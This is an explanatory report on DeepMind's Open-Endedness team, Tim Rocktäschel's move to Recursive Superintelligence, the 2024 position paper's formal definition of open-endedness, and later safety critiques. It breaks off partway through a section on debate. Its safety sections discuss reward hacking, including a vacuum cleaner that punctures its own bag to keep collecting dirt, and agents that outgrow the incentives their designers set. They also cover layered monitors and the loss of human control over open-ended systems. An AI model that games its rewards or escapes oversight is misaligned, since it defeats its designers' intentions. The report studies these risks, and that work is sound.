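# Tim Rocktäschel and Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness team

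## Tim Rocktäschel, the team and his move to Recursive

Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness team is a research group that tries to build AI systems that keep inventing instead of stopping once they have mastered a fixed task. Tim Rocktäschel, a computer scientist at University College London (UCL), led it from May 2022. He has since left and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Roberta Raileanu now leads the team. Under Rocktäschel, team members wrote the position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* for ICML 2024, a major machine learning conference, and worked on Genie, a series of models that generate interactive worlds.

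Google DeepMind funds such work in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. In a job advertisement, it described combining large language models with open-ended learning as "on the critical path" to that goal. It hopes to build systems that can handle situations quite unlike anything in their training.

### The idea of open-endedness

A system is open-ended if it can keep producing things, which researchers call "artifacts", that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An artifact can be a game strategy, a proof, a design or a generated world, and the observer can be a person or a program. A random number generator isn't open-ended because there is nothing to learn from its endless output, and a textbook isn't because it ends, even though a reader can learn a lot from it. The position paper later defined this idea formally.

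The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies living processes by imitating them in software. Biological evolution has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without a goal, whereas simulated evolution usually produces a burst of variety and then little that is new. In the abstract of a 2025 talk (IMOL, *Tim Rocktäschel*), Rocktäschel credited Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune with pioneering the subject within AI.

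Stanley and Lehman are best known for the novelty search algorithm, which rewards a simulated robot only for ending up somewhere new. In mazes full of dead ends, it found the exit more often than an algorithm that rewarded getting closer to the exit, because the direct route kept leading into walls. They generalised the point in a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Raileanu took up the book's argument at a London conference in June 2026, according to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). Someone in the 1800s who wanted a personal computer would have needed the vacuum tube rather than a better abacus. Engineers developed the vacuum tube to amplify radio signals, so a search that kept only what looked like progress towards a computer would have discarded it.

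The argument holds as long as many of the necessary steps look useless at the time. The book makes a stronger claim, that nobody ever invented a prerequisite of a major invention with that invention in mind. That seems too strong, since Apollo engineers developed plenty of parts with the Moon landing in mind.

In software, the usual way to act on this is to copy evolution. A program starts with a population of candidate solutions, mutates them, and selects which to keep. Ordinary evolutionary methods keep the best performers. Open-ended ones also keep candidates that are new, different from the rest or interesting, in case one later combines with something else. Nobody knows how to measure whether a candidate is interesting, so Raileanu's stopgap is to have a large language model guess what a person would find interesting. This is one reason the subject revived when foundation models arrived,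 which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks.

The team's other main tool is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The program is usually an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in an environment to reach goals. An agent that plays one fixed game stops learning once it has mastered the game. Researchers therefore use an automatic curriculum, a training method that keeps choosing or creating tasks just beyond what the agent can already do. Rocktäschel and Raileanu worked with four colleagues on one such method, AMIGo, before either joined the team. According to Air Street Press, AMIGo uses a "teacher" to generate goals for a "student", and the goals get harder as training goes on.

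In a talk at the University of Cambridge while he led the team, Rocktäschel described three lines of work. The first was agents that set their own problems and goals. The second was world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions and so can give agents endless places to learn. The third was self-improvement, in which an AI system generates the data, tasks, prompts or code that make it or its successor better. Promptbreeder, a 2024 paper he wrote with four DeepMind colleagues, describes an example of self-improvement in which a language model evolves both a population of prompts and the instructions it uses to mutate them. In the position paper, the goal is artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

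### Rocktäschel's career

Rocktäschel started out in language processing. His doctorate at UCL, which ran from September 2013 to April 2017 according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, combined learned representations with formal logic. He spent the summer of 2015 as an intern at DeepMind. After his doctorate, he moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in reinforcement learning, with a junior research fellowship at Jesus College.

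In August 2018 he joined Facebook AI Research in London. There he helped build the NetHack Learning Environment, which uses an old dungeon game to test agents. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent cannot rely on memorising levels. By September 2021 he was managing the London laboratory's reinforcement learning team. He moved to DeepMind in May 2022 as a senior staff research scientist and lead of the Open-Endedness team, and became a director in November 2024.

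He kept a post at UCL throughout, as a lecturer from August 2018, an associate professor from October 2021 and Professor of Artificial Intelligence from October 2023, about a year and a half into the DeepMind job. He runs UCL's DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), and several people in this report are current or former members.

### Who was on the team, and who leads it now

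The dblp bibliography lists eight authors for the position paper. Seven of them also co-wrote the first Genie paper, which has 25 authors: Rocktäschel, Edward Hughes, Jack Parker-Holder, Michael Dennis, Yuge Shi, Feryal Behbahani and Aditi Mavalankar. The eighth is Tom Schaul.

Hughes, the first author, trained as a theoretical physicist and wrote his doctoral thesis on string theory. He also advises the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. Dennis did his doctorate under Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and has since worked on making open-ended systems safe and controllable. Parker-Holder spent seven years in finance, interned with Rocktäschel at Facebook and specialises in world models. Schaul, a reinforcement learning researcher, is best known for prioritised experience replay, a method in which an agent learns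 more often from the past experiences it predicted least accurately. Behbahani worked on AdA, a DeepMind agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as fast as people do. Mavalankar and Shi co-authored Genie.

There is little evidence of who remains on the team. Two undated biographies, MATS's *Michael Dennis* and TWIML's *Jack Parker-Holder*, describe Dennis and Parker-Holder as members. Hughes was at DeepMind in 2025, according to Air Street Press' *Edward Hughes (Google DeepMind) to speak at RAAIS 2025*, but that doesn't show where he was a year later.

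The group is easy to confuse with DeepMind's older Open-Ended Learning Team, which published *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* in 2021. That team trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast supply of automatically generated games, so that they could play games they had never seen. Rocktäschel was still at Facebook then, and none of the position paper's eight authors co-wrote the XLand paper. Raileanu is one of its co-authors, and Raileanu (2026) lists an internship at DeepMind in the first half of 2021.

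She came back to DeepMind from Meta in May 2025 and has led the Open-Endedness team since that October. Rocktäschel had supervised her internship at Facebook in 2019, written several papers with her and been an external examiner of her New York University doctorate. The team has kept its name under her. By mid-2026 she was also building a new Open-Ended Discovery group, which Air Street Press described as aiming to find new knowledge, capabilities or algorithms in a self-improving loop.

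Rocktäschel's public biographies do not give the date he left. London Tech Week's 2026 biography, *Tim Rocktaschel*, describes his DeepMind job in the past tense and his UCL chair in the present. Late 2025 is the most likely time, since Raileanu was appointed in October 2025 and Recursive was incorporated around the turn of the year. He is still involved in academic research. The University of Oxford lists him as one of the leaders of BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which Oxford runs with UCL and Imperial College. The lab has £30 million of government funding, according to Ntumba in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

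### Recursive

Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, is Recursive's chief executive. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* names seven co-founders alongside him: Rocktäschel, Clune, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi. Clune is the direct link to the older open-endedness research. *Jeff Clune CV* lists him as a senior research adviser to DeepMind from 2023 to 2025 and as a co-founder of Recursive from January 2026.

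On April 20, 2026, Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, relayed reports that the company, which had about 20 people, had raised $500 million at a $4 billion valuation. When Recursive came out of stealth in May, it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product at that point, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). GV, Google's venture arm, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Google's money was therefore funding a company whose co-founder had just left Google's own laboratory to pursue much the same research. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive had signed a multi-year cloud computing agreement worth $410 million, nearly two thirds of the sum it had raised.

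Rocktäschel's case for all this borrows the idea of an "information barrier" from Stanisław Lem, the Polish science fiction writer and essayist. According to The Decoder, Rocktäschel uses the term for the point at which knowledge grows so fast that people can no longer keep up with it or put it together. Recursive proposes to get past the barrier by automating the whole scientific method. The argument has some force, because a model trained on the literature of every field can look for connections that no specialist has time to find. But machines that do research will also add to the knowledge people can't absorb, so automation gets past the barrier only if people are content to let machines absorb much of it.

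Recursive plans to begin with AI research. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher distinguished using AI to improve something else, which he called just improvement, from recursive self-improvement, in which AI automatically comes up with research ideas, implements them and validates them. He expects this loop to be most powerful when applied to AI, because each gain then feeds back into the system doing the research. AI research is also a practical place to start because its experiments run on computers and many take minutes.

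Recursive published its first technical results on June 11, 2026. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. The system runs many of these threads over long periods and combines the promising ones. It also screens each gain for random variation and for "reward hacks", which are ways of raising a score without doing the job. Recursive reported new best results on three benchmarks.

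| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Best small language model after five minutes' training on one chip (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set quality | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 low-level chip programs (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

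The NanoChat comparison is the most informative, because the rival was a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had been improving the same code. Recursive removed minor reward hacks from that project's best solution before scoring it. It then ran its own system again from a deliberately naive starting point and improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, still slightly better than the public best. Recursive conceded that its system may not have rediscovered the public tricks independently, since the underlying models could already have learned them.

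The gains are real but small. The speedrun record fell by less than 3 percent. Socher said in the Amazon announcement that the system can "outperform years of human optimization". That is true of the final leaderboard, but the system was working on a problem that people had already optimized heavily, largely in public.

A larger doubt comes from Raileanu, who is on the team Rocktäschel used to lead. Recursive chose its benchmarks for their clear metrics, low variance and quick feedback, and she too expects automated research to do well under those conditions. According to Air Street Press's report of her June talk, she was concerned about research that lacks them. On open problems, AI agents improved early and then stalled, while human experts given more time kept improving. The agents were also much better at recombining known methods than at making conceptual leaps. She attributed this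 to the fact that nobody yet knows how to reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end. If she is right, the June results are little evidence either way on whether Recursive can automate science as a whole.

Her own attempt at the problem is DiscoBench, a framework that generates more than 400 million different AI research tasks for agents to train on. In early results, agents did better on unseen problems as the number and variety of training tasks increased. So DeepMind's team and Recursive are now working on much the same problem. Stanley leads an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, which applies AI to scientific discovery.

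In July Socher named Recursive's system the "Eureka machine". Socher (2026) predicted in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that it would eventually produce nearly all of humanity's future inventions. In October the company released its first product, Flint, a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the model has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it fast enough to produce more than 125 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro. Recursive reports that Flint beats every other model of its type under 50 billion parameters on three tests of coding by agents.

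It is harder to tell how much of Flint the Eureka Machine built itself. Constantin (2026) titled an article *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. Recursive is more careful, crediting "our small team of people and agents" with building the model from scratch in under four months and saying the Eureka Machine "helped develop" nearly every part of the process. Strong engineers with good coding tools might have built something similar in that time, so the speed alone doesn't show how much the machine contributed.

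## The position paper's definition and its argument about superintelligence

For decades researchers mostly used "open-ended" informally, or measured it with tools built for simulated evolution. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues offered a definition that applies to any system and is testable in principle. They used it to argue that a superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended, and that AI companies won't build one just by training larger models on more human data.

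### How the definition works

A system produces a sequence of artifacts. An observer who has seen the first t of them uses a predictive model to guess a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t,T) is the error in that guess. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research lab that produces papers and a student at another lab who observes them. Here, ℓ(10,15) is the student's error in predicting the fifteenth paper after reading the first ten.

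The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. Novelty is

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

where E means the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Suppose the student stops reading after ten papers. Whichever future paper you pick, there is a later one that the student would predict even worse. Not every paper has to be more surprising than the last, but surprise can never reach a peak.

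Learnability is

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

This time the future paper stays fixed and the student reads on. Each extra paper must improve the student's prediction of the fifteenth.

Both conditions hold in the simple case ℓ(t,T) = T − t, where the error equals the number of artifacts the observer is looking ahead.

| Artifacts seen | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
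| t = 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The error grows along every row, which is novelty, and shrinks down every column, which is learnability.

A television showing random static is not novel, because the observer soon learns all there is to learn about the static, and after that the thousandth image is no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each switch is a surprise, but the sequence is not learnable because having watched the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

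Taken literally, learnability is so strict that a single paper that taught the student nothing would violate it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version in an appendix, P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ, which requires only that the probability of extra history failing to improve the prediction is below δ. Anyone testing a real system would probably need something like this.

Novelty, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. If the observer's error is ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1), it is 0.5 when predicting one artifact ahead, 0.909 at ten and 0.990 at a hundred. The error always rises for later artifacts and falls as the observer sees more, so the system is open-ended. But the error for the hundred-and-first artifact is only about 0.0001 higher than for the hundredth, and later increases shrink toward zero. Hughes and colleagues do not discuss this case, though it follows directly from their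 inequalities. Requiring a minimum increase would not be an easy fix, since some natural losses, such as the chance of wrongly predicting who wins a game, cannot go above 1.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In the paper's example, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but the system is open-ended for an engineering student. The observer's choice of loss determines which features of an artifact count as interesting. The only rule is that the observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them.

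### Which systems pass

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned largely by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues treat its successive strategies as the artifacts. Expert players found its moves surprising and improved by studying them, yet further training kept producing strategies that beat these players. Hughes and colleagues therefore count AlphaGo as open-ended for a human expert, though only within Go. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more from it.

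AdA, the DeepMind agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks, trained on 25 billion task variants, with priority given to those it could learn most from. An observer would see it gain new abilities in an order that made some sense. But novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network were limited. The team judged that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times the computing power.

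The third case is POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019. It pairs each agent with its own terrain, keeps mutating the terrains, and periodically moves agents to one another's terrains. Some agents eventually solve terrains that agents trained on them directly could not. Stanley and Lehman described this "stepping stone" effect in their book. POET stops producing novelty when its agents can handle every terrain its encoding can describe.

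Strictly speaking, none of the three systems is open-ended, since Go is a finite game and the other two plateau. The team therefore calls a system "finitely open-ended" if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon, which for AdA is about a month. That is sensible, but it needs a looser notion of novelty than the formal one, because any finite run contains a least predictable artifact, and nothing later in the run can be less predictable.

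Foundation models trained on fixed data are the paper's example of systems that are not open-ended. If a model could learn the patterns in its training data, an observer could learn them too, and the model would then produce nothing new to that observer. The model may still seem open-ended to people, because its training data cover so much that people forget the early parts before reaching the end.

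This inference has a gap because it assumes that anyone who has modelled the data can foresee everything a model might build from them. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, yet mathematicians are still finding out what follows from them. Hughes and colleagues partly concede the point by allowing that a model could recombine ideas in its context, the text it is working on, in an open-ended way if something outside the model checked the results.

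### Must a superintelligence be open-ended?

The argument is short enough to set out in steps:

1. An ASI, by definition, does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. An ASI must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.

The argument depends on the extra premise that an ASI must be better than people at invention. "A wide range" of tasks doesn't necessarily include invention, but the premise is easy to grant because few people would call a system superhuman if it couldn't do science.

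A harder question is whether an ASI has to keep inventing. A system could outdo every living scientist and then stop improving. Hughes and colleagues point out that an algorithm built to pass a Turing test need not produce anything new once it has passed, and the same reasoning seems to apply to this system. They could reply that it would eventually lose its lead because human knowledge keeps growing, but it might keep that lead for a very long time, and it would be an ASI throughout.

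The most serious problem is learnability. An ASI might produce work that no human could learn from, and by the paper's definition it would then not be open-ended for humans. The team accepts this, writing that systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. Choosing a different observer, such as another ASI, would preserve the claim that every ASI is open-ended for some observer, but it would remove the link to human benefit. With humans as the observers, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that an ASI must be open-ended to be useful to humans as a source of knowledge.

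In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. There was no readable version. Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

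People have started to learn from the proof anyway. Within two days, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). So "unlearnable" may often mean "not yet explained". Still, a result can be correct and important well before anyone understands it, and the definition doesn't count that in its favor.

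### Four paths to open-ended foundation models

Hughes and colleagues think foundation models supply the broad sense of what people find interesting that earlier open-ended systems lacked. They sketch four overlapping ways to combine foundation models with open-endedness.

Reinforcement learning lets an agent shape its own experience, but in a large world the agent needs to know where to explore. The team suggests a "proxy observer", a foundation model inside the system that steers the agent towards things a person would find new and learnable. An early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that uses a language model to set itself tasks and keeps a library of the skills that work.

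The team could cite earlier work on self-improvement in which models criticised their own answers, debugged their own code and rewarded their own outputs. Self-evaluation is the hard part, because a model that judges its own work inaccurately will learn the wrong lessons.

Task generation would keep an automatic curriculum supplied with new tasks, a need researchers call the "problem problem". The web could supply some of these tasks, and world models such as Genie could generate others.

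The last path is evolutionary search. Random changes to a program or a paragraph usually break it, but a language model can make meaningful changes and help choose which results to keep.

Promptbreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), the team's own example, combines evolution with self-improvement. It began with a population of 50 units, each typically containing two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. Task-prompts are instructions to a language model for approaching a problem, and mutation-prompts are instructions for rewriting task-prompts. The program scored task-prompts on batches of 100 questions with known answers. It then paired units at random and replaced the lower-scoring unit in each pair with a mutated copy of the other, typically for 20 to 30 generations. The language model also rewrote the mutation-prompts, following an instruction to "summarize and improve" them,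 so the way it revised task-prompts could improve too.

The table compares Promptbreeder with the best rival method on the same model, Google's PaLM 2-L, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Best rival | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning) | 50.1% | 71.8% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.7% | 99.7% |

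On a test of recognising hate speech, it scored 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for a simple handwritten prompt. Removing the self-referential parts lowered performance in nearly every case, which is decent evidence that they mattered. But the prompt behind the GSM8K score was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which looks more like a quirk of one model than a better way of reasoning.

Promptbreeder is also not open-ended in the later paper's sense. With worked examples it reached 100 percent on MultiArith, after which selection could not raise the score further. Fernando and colleagues also acknowledge that it changes only the content of the prompts, not the procedure for using them.

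### When can a closed system keep improving?

Schaul, one of the position paper's eight authors, took up the general version of this problem a few months later. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considered a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it starts. He argued that an agent inside it can master any ability if three conditions hold:

- Feedback: the agent gets informative signals that stay aligned with what the outside observer actually wants.
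- Coverage: the agent keeps generating data broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough memory and computing power.

He called the process "Socratic learning" when the agent works in language and its outputs become its later inputs. He set scale aside as a temporary obstacle and focused on the other two conditions. Feedback is the more difficult of these. The observer sits outside the system, so the agent must learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function, that it can't correct.

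Schaul thought that no existing way of training language models met the feedback condition. Predicting the next word gives a reliable signal, but for the wrong goal. Human ratings track what people want, but they have to come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those ratings works inside a closed system, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

He proposed having the agent play many "language games", each with rules and a score. It's much easier to write a reliable score for one narrow game than for everything at once. A "meta-critic" would only need to judge which games were worth playing, and could do so after seeing the results. This reduces the feedback problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to design a reliable meta-critic.

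Schaul's worked example was a closed system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The agent earns a point for each new proof that a checker such as Lean accepts, and it builds up reusable lemmas until it can prove the hypothesis. Two years later, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Claude and Alpöge produced a proof that Lean accepted, but they did not use a closed system. Claude had learned from human mathematics, and Alpöge guided it over months of repeated attempts. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well because, as Schaul noted, a proof checker avoids most of the feedback problem.

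### Did scaling plateau?

In the position paper, Hughes and colleagues forecast that improvement from "scaling alone" on passive data (data collected in advance) would "soon plateau". Their reasons were that developers might run out of good text and images, and that the written record rarely shows how people make discoveries. Finished papers, for example, describe few of the failed attempts behind them.

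A clean test would scale up training on passive data alone and see whether the gains flattened. Developers added much more than passive data to get the striking results of 2025 and 2026, so those results don't provide such a test.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, relies explicitly on search. It keeps a population of programs, has language models modify the better ones and scores the results, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. It also uses techniques that preserve variety, so that one early success doesn't take over the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that its uses include data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication code. Its method is very close to the position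 paper's evolutionary path, but people supply the goal and usually the scoring program, which can be hard work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

OpenAI's mathematical results look different. In May 2026 one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, without special training for mathematics or an added system for searching through proof strategies.

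In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). They took an average of about three hours of computing time, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported.

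Reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot to these models, though OpenAI did not say in its announcement of the Erdős result how it trained the model. The researchers behind its 2025 gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The company is unlikely to have dropped the approach a year later. A model that reasons for hours can also try and discard many ideas, which is a kind of search even without a separate program to organise it.

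So the forecast looks right in the weak sense that the most capable systems did not come from passive data alone. This does not show that gains from passive data plateaued, because a developer would add reinforcement learning whenever it improved models more than additional data would, even if more data still helped.

The results also only partly support the paper's larger claim about open-endedness. Reinforcement learning is one of the paper's four paths, but OpenAI's model didn't need an evolving population or its own goals to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. People chose the questions it worked on. AI may therefore become superhuman at answering questions well before it is good at choosing which to ask.

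## The paper's safety discussion, its critics and later views on safety

Hughes and colleagues end the position paper with a short section on safety. They think researchers have to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on a system's design. They describe solutions to the problems they list as "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system that people would want.

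### Five areas of risk

The list is ordered by how knowledge passes between AI systems and people, starting with what AI creates and does on its own. A system that searches for new molecules might find a poison as easily as a medicine. The danger grows if the system also acts, because it may satisfy its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt forever. Hughes and colleagues hope to borrow remedies from reinforcement learning, such as penalties for large side effects.

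People also have to understand what the AI creates. If a search produced a new kind of neural network, someone would have to work out how it functions before trusting it, and neuroscientists still haven't managed that for the brain. Hughes and colleagues suggest automating some of this work, or building systems whose goal is to teach the people watching them.

People may be unable to guide an open-ended system even if they understand it, because such systems often have no clear objective to adjust. A system free to explore all of mathematics, for example, might end up pursuing obscure theorems. One option is to let people choose which results the system builds on. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked, worked this way.

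Society then has to adapt to whatever open-ended systems produce. Hughes and colleagues worry about feedback loops like those behind a flash crash, in which share prices collapse within minutes. They want decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly, before a harmful technology becomes entrenched.

Finally, a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Two systems that each keep inventing might interact in a way that makes both stop inventing, which would leave people unable to respond to new problems. Hughes and colleagues therefore want safety to be "anti-fragile", meaning that it gets stronger with each failure, though this only works for failures that people notice and survive.

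### Does being learnable make a system safe?

The paper's central safety claim is that a system may be unsafe if people can no longer learn from its artifacts. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, the system also stops being open-ended for those people. The idea is appealing because anyone who wanted a useful open-ended system would also have to solve part of the safety problem.

The part about open-endedness follows directly from the definition. The part about safety doesn't, so the "may" is well placed.

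A system can be learnable and still be harmful. If a system invented computer viruses, each building on the last, a security expert who studied them would get better at predicting the next one, but the viruses would still be harmful. Being able to predict something also doesn't mean people can control it. Meteorologists forecast hurricanes far better than they did fifty years ago but still can't stop them.

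The formal condition is also weaker than the everyday word "learnable" suggests, because it requires the observer's error to fall but not to become small. An observer whose error goes from 100 to 99 to 98 meets the condition while still predicting poorly. The observer also chooses which features to predict, so a chemist who looks only at how tightly a drug binds to its target could find a drug-designing system learnable while learning nothing about whether its drugs damage the liver.

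Nor is an unlearnable artifact always dangerous. The unreadable, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis put nobody at risk.

Oversight usually requires some understanding, because people who can't follow a system's work can't give it informed direction. It also requires the power to stop the system or change its course, which learnability doesn't provide.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had asked four years earlier whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They separated three things that can come apart:

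- The ideal objective is what the designer actually wants, including safety.
- The explicit incentives are what the search rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

Biological evolution illustrates the gaps. Suppose its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, yet the people it produced want food and sex, and use contraception. The designer of an ordinary AI system tries to reward what she wants. In open-ended search, the reward is often a guess about what conditions will lead to something good, so the designer's influence is much less direct.

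Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people outgrowing evolution's incentive, so it may even be desirable for AI agents to outgrow theirs. Relying on this would be risky, because an agent that can outgrow a bad incentive can also outgrow a good one. Contraception, for example, would look like a failure to a designer who wanted people to have as many offspring as possible.

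The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations and proposed experiments instead. One is to run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If they drifted far, designers would have little hope of predicting the outcome.

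Hughes and colleagues cited the earlier paper in 2024 and wrote that directing a system effectively while keeping it open-ended was still "an open problem".

### What Sheth and colleagues added

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues made a fuller critique in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025). They argue that open-ended AI brings underexplored risks to alignment, predictability and control. They adopt the 2024 definition and warn that, under its novelty condition, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, so nobody can check in advance that everything the system will produce is safe.

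In their formal version, a higher average loss means a lower average probability of predicting the artifact, which isn't quite right. With the usual loss, −log P, an observer who always gives the artifact a 50 percent chance has an average loss of 0.69. One who gives it 90 percent four times out of five, and 1 percent otherwise, has a higher average loss, 1.01, but also a higher average probability, 72 percent. This error does little to weaken the argument. A more important problem is that unpredictable artifacts aren't necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but they were always legal moves in Go. The worry applies where some possible artifacts would be catastrophic, as in biology.

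Hughes and colleagues had already conceded much of the case.

| Point in the 2025 paper | In the 2024 paper? |
|---|---|
| Later artifacts are hard to predict | Yes |
| There may be no clear objective to adjust | Yes |
| People may not understand complex artifacts | Yes |
| Safe parts can interact to cause harm | Yes |
| Society may struggle to keep up | Yes |
| Safety tests go out of date as the system's goals change | Only as a general call for safety that adapts |
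| Runs are hard to reproduce and trace | No |
| It is unclear who is accountable for harm | No |

The point about tests is the most important addition. A company can test a fixed model and then release it, but if the system keeps changing, passing a test in March is weak evidence about the system in June.

Sheth and colleagues also propose a trilemma, in which an open-ended system can't have speed, novelty and safety at once. They assert this without deriving it, and it seems too strong. Where checking is quick and reliable, as with formal proofs, a system can be fast and inventive without much danger. The trilemma is more convincing in drug discovery, where proper checks take years.

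They ask for layered oversight, in which monitors that need little compute examine every artifact and pass suspicious ones to people or larger models. They also want a "complexity budget" to keep artifacts within what people can evaluate, and limits on how far a search may stray from what is familiar. If those limits move with the system, it can still reach something dangerous through many small steps, but if they are fixed, it may run out of new things to find.

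The 2025 paper is also more specific about who should act. Sheth and colleagues write that funders should pay for safety research, companies should assess catastrophic risks with outsiders, and policymakers should require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems. They don't define "sufficiently capable".

### Can debate help people judge what they can't check?

Both position papers mention debate as a way to keep people in charge of systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws in the argument.

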